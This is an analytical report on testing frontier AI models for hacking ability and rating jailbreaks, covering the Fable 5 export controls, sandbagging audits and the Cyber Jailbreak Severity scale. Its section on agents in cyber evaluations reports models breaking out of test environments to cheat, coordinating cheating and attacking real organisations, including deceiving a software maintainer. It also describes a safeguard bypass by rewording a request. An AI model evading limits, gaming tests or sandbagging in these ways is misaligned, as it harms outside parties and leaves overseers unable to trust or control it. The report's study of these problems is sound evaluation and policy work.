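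Kimi K3 was much weaker at the hardest part of exploit development. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the best models did so on 20. Because of how Moonshot AI hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability therefore uses only ExploitBench and is less certain than their estimates for other models.

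These comparisons rank the models by skill, not by how much help an ordinary user can get. The testers used the American models with their classifiers off, which the public cannot do. Kimi K3 gave the testers whatever hacking help it could. Someone who wanted an exploit might therefore get more from Kimi K3 than from a better model that blocked the request. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusal training, so for these models J is close to C whatever the developer intended.

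### The test on classified systems

American intelligence agencies have tried Mythos on real government networks. A US official told AP in June 2026 that Anthropic and the agencies had run the exercise through Project Glasswing. The official said the model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a Senate hearing on June 11. He said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment.

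Breaking in requires a working exploit, and a model can know about a flaw without being able to write one. On ExploitBench, the best models achieved full control in only about half of the cases, even though the testers had given them the patch. Mythos may have broken into some of the classified systems, but the official's account does not establish that it did. Neither account gives the number of flaws, their severity or the access the model started with.

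Warner spoke the day before the export controls on Fable 5, so the stronger version was already circulating in Washington when officials made their decision. But the exercise used Mythos, which the agencies already had. It provided evidence about the underlying model's capability, but none about how easily someone could get that capability out of Fable 5.

### Hidden ability and mismatched versions

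A model can be measured badly even with its safeguards removed, because small choices in how it is tested can change its scores. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai had supplied for mathematics questions, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5–10%. Testers who don't know a model well may miss something similar in a hacking test and never learn how much it lowered the score.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to correct. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared five models and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. The first team trained two of the models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages.

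The testers spent up to 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, accusing all three honest models of sandbagging and missing one of the two sandbaggers. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, slightly fewer than the 2.5 that coin tosses would get on average.

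In the contest, training a sandbagging model on one correct answer from the test restored its full performance. The same training also improved some honest models, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This is a problem for someone trying to catch a sandbagging model, but much less of a problem for someone who only wants to know C, because they can use the higher score.

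Training the models to stop refusing did not bring back the hidden ability, so a helpful-only version could still sandbag. The remedy that worked involves training the model, which testers can do with open-weight models but need the developer's permission to do with closed ones. It may also work less well outside the contest. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden ability may be easier to restore in a model locked with a password than in one that holds back for its own reasons.

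Testers can also measure the wrong version of a model. UK AISI's first results for Mythos Preview were out of date within about a month, when a newer version did better. With GLM-5.2, CAISI could check the version itself. It ran the compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers, and reproduced two of the company's published scores to confirm that nothing had gone wrong. Testers of a closed model largely have to trust the developer's word that the version they receive has the same abilities as the one on sale.

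### When testers still need a jailbreak

Most people who want to test a closed model cannot get a version with fewer safeguards. Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore all have institutes like UK AISI, but UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The other institutes, like most independent researchers, may have no way to get past a model's refusals except by jailbreaking the public version. Testing a jailbroken model gives a lower bound on C, which is loose if the jailbreak is poor.

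Testers with full access still need jailbreaks to test the safeguards. CAISI ran a second set of tests on the public versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other models. It tried known jailbreaks, and in the exploit tasks it counted how many messages a model completed before refusing or being blocked by a safeguard, up to a limit of 300. If a jailbroken public version did better than the supposedly unrestricted one, the developer might have supplied a weaker model for the test.

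Amazon's researchers also had access to Mythos, so they did not need a jailbreak to learn what the underlying model could do. Their finding is therefore mainly evidence about Fable 5's safeguards. Officials who wanted to know how dangerous the model was had better sources, including UK AISI's published results and their own agencies' tests.

### Agents that reached real systems

An agent without classifiers is also more dangerous to people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each learned or disclosed that agents in cyber evaluations had acted against real organisations.

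OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, there had been warnings weeks earlier, when models that OpenAI was training used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their way of communicating.

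Anthropic has identified four incidents in which its models attacked real targets, one of them in January 2026, all in tests built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open, so they did not have to break out of anything. Anthropic at first thought that the models had attacked because they believed everything was a simulation. After a closer investigation, it concluded that they had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the targets were real, and reckless in pursuing the task.

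UK AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose. Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, three days after the activity began. It found no evidence of lasting harm.

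The agents were still trying to complete the tasks the testers had set. In some of UK AISI's runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, but other agents broke the rules even with correct instructions. This rule-breaking is much like the cheating in the transcripts. In an earlier, unsolvable test, a model had used an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own systems.

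Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But testers have to turn the classifiers off to measure what the model can do without them, so the test environment has to provide the protection. UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving an agent internet access. It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can stop an agent, and checks that each task is solvable. Anthropic has set conditions that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

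Tighter controls may lower the scores, because an agent that cannot download a tool may fail at a task that a real attacker could complete with it. Testers can reduce this effect by supplying common tools in advance, though they cannot foresee everything an agent might need. They also cannot rely on newer models to avoid harmful actions. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

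## Uplift and severity: comparing a jailbreak with what attackers already have

A jailbreak adds little if attackers can already do the same work with another AI model or ordinary hacking software. Security specialists used this argument against the Fable 5 controls in June 2026, and Anthropic then built it into a scale for rating jailbreaks.

### The case for comparing tools

On June 15, three days after the order, dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The signatories, who included Katie Moussouris, wrote that other models, naming GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the findings in the jailbreak reports. They also questioned whether the findings counted as offensive capabilities.

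Their argument depends on two claims. The first is that restricting a model reduces harm only if it takes away something attackers can't easily get elsewhere. The second is that everything Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable 5 was easy to get elsewhere. Anthropic's later tests on weaker models support the second claim, at least for the flaws in Amazon's report.

The letter also claimed that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Test results on this are mixed. In CAISI's comparison, Mythos Preview was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits but not at capture-the-flag challenges. The signatories were comparing models they used every day for defence, and several models may be good enough for that work. Mythos Preview's lead at building exploits would matter more to an attacker who needs a working exploit for a well-protected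 target.

### Ten simple flaws and ten hard ones

A comparison can show no uplift because the tasks were too easy. Suppose testers give ten programs, each with one simple flaw, to a jailbroken model and to the best model that needs no jailbreak. Both find all ten flaws, so the jailbreak adds nothing on these tasks. The table also gives two invented results for the same jailbreak on ten hard flaws.

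| | Simple flaws found | Hard flaws found, case A | Hard flaws found, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model that needs no jailbreak | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Jailbroken model | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Uplift | 0 | 0 | 7 |

In case A, the classifier detects and blocks the harder work, so the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new. In case B, the jailbreak lets them find seven flaws that they could not have found with any other model. The results on simple flaws are the same in both cases, so testers who checked only for those can't tell which case they are in.

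Tasks that no model can do are just as uninformative, because every model scores zero. Testers therefore need tasks of varying difficulty, including a fairly large number of hard ones. If a jailbroken model finds none of ten hard flaws, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If it finds none of 100, that upper limit falls to about 3%.

Simple flaws were a reasonable choice for Amazon's researchers if they wanted to test refusals, but a poor one for measuring uplift. Anthropic's test of weaker models had the same problem because it used the same flaws.

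### Cost, speed and skill

Success rates also leave out the cost of each success. Suppose a human expert and a jailbroken model both find every exploitable flaw in the programs they examine, but the expert charges $2,000 per program and the model costs $20. An attacker with $20,000 can have the expert examine 10 programs or the model examine 1,000. If one program in ten has an exploitable flaw, the expert finds about one and the model about 100. Their success rates are the same, so J − B is zero, but the attacker who uses the model gets 100 times as many flaws.

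According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a jailbreak can also count as severe on Anthropic's scale if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires.

There is some evidence that AI is reducing the expertise attackers need. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) summarises Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, but only 54 had used it for lateral movement (moving from one machine to others inside a network). Anthropic found that AI could now carry out such steps for people who lacked the knowledge to do them.

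The least skilled attackers in the study used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic rated 56% of the attackers as medium risk or higher in the second half of the period, up from 33% in the first half.

These figures describe attackers whom Anthropic had caught and whose activity it could reconstruct in detail, and such attackers may not be typical. The study also did not measure what the same people could have done with another company's model, so it is better evidence that AI helps unskilled attackers than that any one model gives them uplift.

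The cost argument is weaker when the alternative is another AI model instead of a human expert. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the same demonstration exploit as Fable 5, and smaller models usually cost less to run. Someone who only wanted that exploit would probably have saved money by using Haiku, unless Haiku needed much more help or many more attempts. Fable 5 might have been cheaper for harder work if it succeeded in far fewer attempts.

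### A rising baseline

As other models improve, a jailbreak that once gave attackers a large advantage may give them almost none. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in February 2026 that capabilities that are advanced today may become common defensive practice.

By the autumn, this was happening to one of the skills that had made Mythos alarming. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI), on ExploitBench. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 runs (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded.

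Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was asking for tighter regulation at the time, so it had a motive to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous. But the result also weakened any claim that Anthropic's own model was unique. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3 in late September, according to Tom's Hardware.

Once people can download GLM-5.3, even a perfect jailbreak of a Mythos-class model would provide little uplift, so restricting that one model would achieve little. The exploits would still do just as much damage to victims.

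A rule based only on uplift can also let several developers release models that none of them could have justified releasing alone. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. If one releases its model without safeguards, the other four can each correctly argue that releasing theirs gives attackers no new capability. But attackers would then have five suppliers, and a government that later restricted only one of them would achieve nothing.

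It is also unclear whether the baseline should include other models that attackers can jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it cost the research organisation FAR.AI to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300, while FAR.AI did not reliably jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A realistic account of an attacker's options would include Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but including them would make a jailbreak of Fable 5 look less serious because its competitors had weaker safeguards.

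Some tools in the baseline are less available than they appear. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, but Tom's Hardware points out that a version with its refusals removed takes an enormous amount of computing power to run at a useful speed. An intelligence service could afford it, but a teenager probably could not. Testers should therefore report each rating with the tools they used for comparison, the date, and the kind of attacker they had in mind.

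Although uplift fades, delaying attackers' access can be valuable because it gives defenders a few months with a tool that most attackers lack, even if everyone has it by the end of the year. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. The figure is Anthropic's, and the vulnerabilities may not all have been repaired.

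### Four categories of cyber use

Anthropic also uses the comparison with other tools to decide which requests Fable 5 should refuse. In early July 2026, soon after the model returned, Anthropic published a list that sorts cyber requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data, hiding from antivirus software | Block all of it |
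| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, password attacks, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents | Allow it, apart from false alarms |

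"Dual use" activities are those that both attackers and defenders need. Some prohibited activities also have defensive uses. For example, security teams regularly practise hiding from antivirus software, but Anthropic prohibits it because it can do great harm and often appears in real attacks. Some related activities, such as fraud without malware and cheating in games, fall outside these categories, although other classifiers may block them.

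Finding vulnerabilities appears in two categories, which differ in uplift. An earlier scheme put it in only one. *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card (its published account of a model's tests), gives vulnerability detection as the example of ordinary dual use and exploit development as the example of high-risk dual use. By July, a request to find a flaw could be high-risk one month and low-risk the next if another company had released a better model.

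This rule is hard to apply in advance. When a classifier receives a request and some code, often nobody knows whether the code contains a flaw, let alone whether other models could find it. The classifier's output is therefore a guess based on signs such as how complex or important the software is. This helps explain why Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones.

Help Net Security reports that in October 2026, Anthropic expanded a programme that checks who is asking for high-risk work and whether they have permission. Approved defenders can analyse malware and confirm vulnerabilities. Approved testing teams can also attack systems they have permission to test. A small group, which Anthropic reviews with the US government, can test systems such as power grids and flight software.

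Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on multistage attacks at three levels of access, making five attempts at each of ten challenges per level. Without approval, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With a defender's access, 4 attempts succeeded and the safeguards blocked the other 46 at some point. With a testing team's access, the safeguards blocked nothing and 34 attempts succeeded.

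A perfect jailbreak of the public version could therefore raise an ordinary user's success rate on this test from zero to about 68%. To calculate the uplift, testers would still have to subtract the success rate that user could achieve with other models.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

With the categories, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores on four axes:

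- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the jailbreak works on. It scores 0 if it works on only one vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
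- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. It gets full marks if it is already public or very easy to find. It scores 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

Capability gain is the hacking skill a jailbreak supplies, while ease of weaponization depends on the prompting skill it requires. A jailbreak that is hard to use may still produce expert work, and an easy one may produce only what any beginner could find online. Unreliable output also lowers the capability gain, because the attacker still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace. If the model reports 50 flaws and only three are real, the attacker has to be able to pick out those three.

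The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. Each level is several times more serious than the last, so adding points is a little like multiplying the quantities behind them. For example, a jailbreak that is twice as useful and works on twice as many targets would do roughly four times the damage. By the same logic, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new should rate zero overall, but addition would still count its other three scores. Anthropic therefore needs a special rule that stops scoring and assigns CJS-0 when the capability gain is zero, however broad, easy or well known the jailbreak is.

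An assessor may raise the calculated level but never lower it. According to Anthropic, an assessor might raise it because the model has found a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the jailbreak rarely works. Other reasons are that the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, or that the jailbreak could become more dangerous when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with invented and historical cases. According to Mitchell, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a website's database, rates CJS-0 because it appears in common tutorials.

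Anthropic's Log4Shell example is among these cases. A jailbreak that finds the flaw today rates CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. An attacker could still use Log4Shell against an unpatched server, but would not need the jailbreak to do it.

### Rating the Amazon finding

An unofficial rating of Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if the assessor considered only the flaws described in the report. Weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit, so the capability gain is zero and scoring stops there.

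The other axes would matter a lot if the assessor found even a small capability gain. The wording worked on several flaws, so it would score above zero on breadth. Its ease of weaponization is harder to judge, because anyone can type "fix this code" but the researchers needed several manual steps to produce their test scripts. Discoverability would have been high even while Amazon kept the report private, because programmers ask for bug fixes all the time, and it would have reached the top score once the press printed the phrase.

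The rating therefore depends almost entirely on the capability gain on harder code, which nobody has published a measurement of. CJS-0 is the correct rating for what the researchers demonstrated, but the scale has no level for a jailbreak untested on hard tasks. An official who saw only "CJS-0" might take it as proof that the wording was harmless on every task, so a published rating should list the tasks it is based on.

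The rule about raising a level might also have helped the government's case, because Anthropic lists the lack of a quick fix as a reason for a higher rating and took 18 days after the order to release a new classifier. But Anthropic does not explain in its post whether an assessor can raise a finding after a zero has stopped the scoring. If so, officials could have asked for a higher rating on June 12; if not, one judgement about capability gain would have overridden every other concern.

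With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have seen where they disagreed. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote on June 26 that the exact severity of the finding remained contested. On these axes, Anthropic was arguing about capability gain on the flaws in the report, while the administration worried about breadth and about capability gain on tasks nobody had tested.

### Criticism and later versions

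Anthropic had an obvious interest in how the scale turned out. Its main defence in June was that other models could do the same things, and in July it proposed a scale that stops scoring a jailbreak if that is true. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the Amazon jailbreak was minor at most, but accused the company of trying to write rules for the whole industry. However, the comparison predates the dispute, since Brown and colleagues subtracted a weak model's results from a jailbroken model's in 2025.

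Capability gain is also hard to score consistently. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a study in which nine security experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. Some experts were much more confident than others. If a developer and a government each chose their own experts, they could easily reach different scores, and the difference between zero and a small gain could decide the rating.

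Adding scores together can also hide a severe effect of one kind. Companies rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines a flaw's effects on the secrecy, integrity and availability of data. *The CVSS Deception* (Islam, 2024) warns that the combined score can underrate a flaw that does severe damage in only one of these ways.

A jailbreak can also be severe on only one axis. A secret, difficult technique that finds one devastating flaw may score well only on capability gain, while a popular trick that helps a little may score on all four. Anthropic's rule allowing higher ratings can correct this if the assessor chooses to use it.

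Other critics think narrow jailbreaks deserve more concern than such scales suggest. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk areas are still dangerous, citing the shutdown of Fable 5. The general point is sound, since an attacker may need only one exploit, but the shutdown is a weak example because it is evidence of how worried officials were rather than of what the jailbreak could do.

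According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic was developing the scale with Microsoft, Google, other Glasswing partners and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the original finding. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, describes how Anthropic also uses the scale to rate jailbreaks that outside researchers submit through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. The post adds that OpenAI's equivalent programme for ChatGPT did not yet accept jailbreaks.

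In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a similar scale called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* notes that it closely resembles Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The framework is still a proposal. The forum asked for comments until December 21 and advised against relying on this version in the meantime.

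The forum's framework scores four similar factors from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope describe how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery describe how likely someone is to use it. Capability gain again matters most, because it limits how low or high the final rating can go. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would normally score zero for capability gain, since criminals already sell that service. It would score higher if it produced a better attack than the ones they sell. The forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that developers should handle it through their usual policies.

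The two ends of the forum's scale for capability gain use different comparisons, as Tom's Hardware describes them. A score of 0 means that the jailbroken model is no better than existing tools (J compared with B), while 3 means that it performs about as well as it would without safeguards (J compared with C). Suppose existing tools complete 38 of 100 tasks, and the unrestricted and jailbroken models each complete 40. The jailbreak has recovered everything the safeguards withheld, which fits a score of 3, but an attacker can complete only two more tasks than with existing tools. The forum would need to say which comparison decides such a case.

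### Scoring without a baseline

Other schemes do not compare a jailbreak with outside tools, so they can give very different results for a jailbreak that unlocks nothing new.

| Scheme | What it rates | Result if other tools already do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | A jailbreak | CJS-0 |
| Jailbreak Rating Framework | A jailbreak | Zero capability gain, which limits the final rating |
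| Scale AI's scoring | A conversation | Can still be critical |
| MLCommons benchmark | A model | Unsafe answers still count |

Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers and governments, scores the request separately from the response. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain that graders judge the request before reading the answer, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. Graders judge the response by what the user would still have to do to cause harm. A user who gets an explanation still has to write the code, while one who gets working code only has to choose a target.

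The two scores together determine whether a finding is medium, high or critical. If the model returns a working attack scanner, the finding is medium when the user asked to check their own code and critical when the user named a victim. Scale AI also scores each conversation as a whole, because attackers may split a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces. It counts a refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

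Amazon's request to fix code would look defensive under this system. If Fable 5 returned only patches, there would probably be no violation, but a working exploit might be a medium finding, even though Haiku 4.5 could write the same one. Scale AI calls its response score "capability uplift", but the score measures how close the answer brings someone to an attack, without subtracting what other tools could have given them.

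Oathout and colleagues offer some evidence about those other tools. In September 2026, Scale AI gave 1,849 cyber misuse prompts to six models. The most permissive was an open-weight model, which 44% of the time gave an offensive answer specific enough to act on. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and two of them less than 1%. An AI judge rated single answers, so the percentages measure how readily each model helps, not whether its code would work.

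The MLCommons benchmark covers eleven types of harm, but none is specifically about hacking, and it leaves out AI agents and conversations longer than one exchange. Maple and colleagues found that the three smallest models lost the most safety under attack, about 21 percentage points on average, although they call this result tentative. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak of such a model could easily rate CJS-0 if the model was too weak to add anything to what existing tools can do.

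0DIN, which rewards people for reporting jailbreaks, gives weight to how many models a technique works on. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a technique that breaks ten models as fundamentally more dangerous than one that breaks a single model. If one developer fixes its own product, an attacker can still use the technique on the other nine.

Microsoft, by contrast, judges an incident by its consequences, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The same jailbreak may do little in a chatbot that can only write text, but much more in an agent that can read a company's files and run commands. The severity scales rate what a technique could give an attacker in general, so a company that runs such an agent would still have to work out what the jailbreak could do with the agent's files and permissions.

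## When a jailbreak justifies government action

Even with a severity rating, officials who learn of a jailbreak have to decide whether to act. They could mistakenly restrict a model that adds little risk, which takes a useful tool away from its users, or leave a dangerous one in use. In June 2026 the administration was more worried about leaving a dangerous model in use, and it restricted one that Anthropic and many security specialists thought added little risk.

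### Weighing the two errors

Suppose p is the probability that a jailbreak gives attackers dangerous help they could not get elsewhere, and H is the harm they would then do before someone fixed it. R is the loss from suspending the model, which users bear whether or not the danger is real. Leaving the model in use has an expected harm of p × H, so suspending it makes sense when p is greater than R/H. If the possible harm is ten times the loss from a suspension, officials should act once they think the danger is more than 10% likely, and if it is a hundred times the loss, the threshold falls to 1%.

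Deciding how much a jailbreak should raise p is harder. Suppose there are 1,000 released models as capable as Fable 5, and 50 of them are dangerous, meaning that a reworded request gets past their safeguards even for dangerous work. Nearly every model has some weakness, so testers find a narrow jailbreak in all 50 dangerous models and in 900 of the others. An official who hears only that testers have jailbroken one of these models should raise the chance that it is dangerous from 5% to 5.3%, because 50 of the 950 jailbroken models are dangerous.

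Testers then try each jailbreak on hard tasks that weaker models fail. Suppose the jailbreak seems to work on these tasks in 40 of the 50 dangerous models and, because the test is imperfect, in 45 of the other 900. A positive result raises the probability that a model is dangerous to 40 in 85, or about 47%, and a negative one lowers it to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but an official with a 10% threshold for acting would learn far more from this second test than from the jailbreak alone.

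### The case for the June order

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5, so could America's foreign adversaries. Amazon's researchers had done it in two days with an everyday phrase. A foreign intelligence service could assign many people to the problem for months and would not tell Anthropic what it found. If officials had waited for proof of harm, they might not have had it until the victims noticed.

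The ease of the bypass is also evidence of danger. Suppose in the invented example testers find such an easy bypass in all 50 dangerous models but in only 300 of the others. The probability of danger is then 50 in 350, or about 14%, above the 10% threshold. Officials could reasonably have reached a similar conclusion, because a classifier that misses a plain rewording may be reacting more to the wording of a request than to what the answer would reveal.

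Officials also had reasons to expect serious harm if they were right. Anthropic had warned about the underlying model's abilities, and a senator had just claimed that Mythos broke into classified systems. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The suspension was also reversible, unlike a theft of data, and officials lifted it 18 days later.

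Anthropic's answer to this danger was to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce, and to monitor use closely enough to shut down attacks quickly. That should reduce the harm from most jailbreaks. But an attacker who asks for a bug fix looks like any other programmer, so monitoring may be least effective against the kind of bypass Amazon found.

The weakest part of the government's case is the lack of published evidence that Amazon's wording, or something like it, worked on harder code. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, so its specialists could probably have checked this within days. A short suspension during that check would have been easier to defend than an 18-day one without such evidence.

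Export controls were also a poor match for the danger. They restrict foreigners, but an American criminal could have typed the same words.

### Replies from Anthropic and security specialists

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It wrote that new releases of frontier models would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to every company. Applied to the invented example, the argument is that 950 of the 1,000 models have a narrow jailbreak, so we learn little about any particular model by finding one.

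The warning about the whole industry was exaggerated if officials meant the standard only for models with Mythos's abilities, as one of them suggested at the time. But that standard would have covered more models as they caught up with Mythos. By the autumn it might have covered GLM-5.3, which no government could recall because anyone could download it.

Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On June 12 it received a spoken account of the evidence and a letter that gave no reasons. A formal process might have been too slow for officials who feared an attack within days. A law could address this by allowing a brief emergency suspension that ends automatically unless the government produces evidence.

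The security specialists' open letter focused more on what defenders would lose. More than 100 people eventually signed it, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, AP reported. They warned that taking away the best defensive tools "without a good reason" was dangerous while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly, and that the order could help those adversaries more than it hurt them. According to CyberScoop, they also wrote that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. The order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help with finding and patching flaws.

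Two of the signatories' own points weaken their argument about defenders. They complained that Fable 5's safeguards were so sensitive that the model refused basic defensive tasks on launch day, and security workers joked about it. If so, those workers lost little when the model became unavailable. And if rival models were about as good, as the signatories also said, defenders could switch to them as easily as attackers could.

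The argument is stronger for Mythos 5, which the order also covered and which selected defenders used with fewer safeguards. But those defenders probably still had access to the older Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. The suspension therefore probably hurt mostly people who used Fable 5 for ordinary work.

### Calls for stricter rules

The order's most visible defenders were administration officials. Some politicians who wanted tighter AI regulation objected to how the government had acted. Senator Mark Warner, who had made the claim about classified systems, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models might sometimes be warranted, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. He said the administration's hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives.

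Warner wanted Congress to pass a law on testing and approving frontier models. Such a law would be stricter than the June order in one respect, because it would apply to every developer before release, not just to one company after a bad report. Companies would also know the standard in advance.

In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to freeze the development of frontier models (Nagle, 2026, *Just the Docs*). The nonprofits cited the risks of cyberattacks and catastrophe. A freeze would apply whether or not anyone had jailbroken a model, so better safeguards would not meet their demand.

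### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires several agencies to build a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

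The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The order places this period before the release to partners, though many press reports described it as a month of testing before public release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a still earlier one would have made the process mandatory.

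The order also directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. This is consistent with the specialists' view that defenders should have access to capable models.

Section 3 of the order says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence for releasing an AI model. Yet in a letter on June 12, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving two models to foreigners. The letter does not formally conflict with the order, because the clause limits only the powers that Section 3 creates, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, such as export laws. But a company that read the order on June 2 would hardly have expected such a letter ten days later.

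Critics doubt that the system is as voluntary as it looks. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label. "The NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," he wrote (Breaking Defense, 2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, not a civilian body such as NIST.

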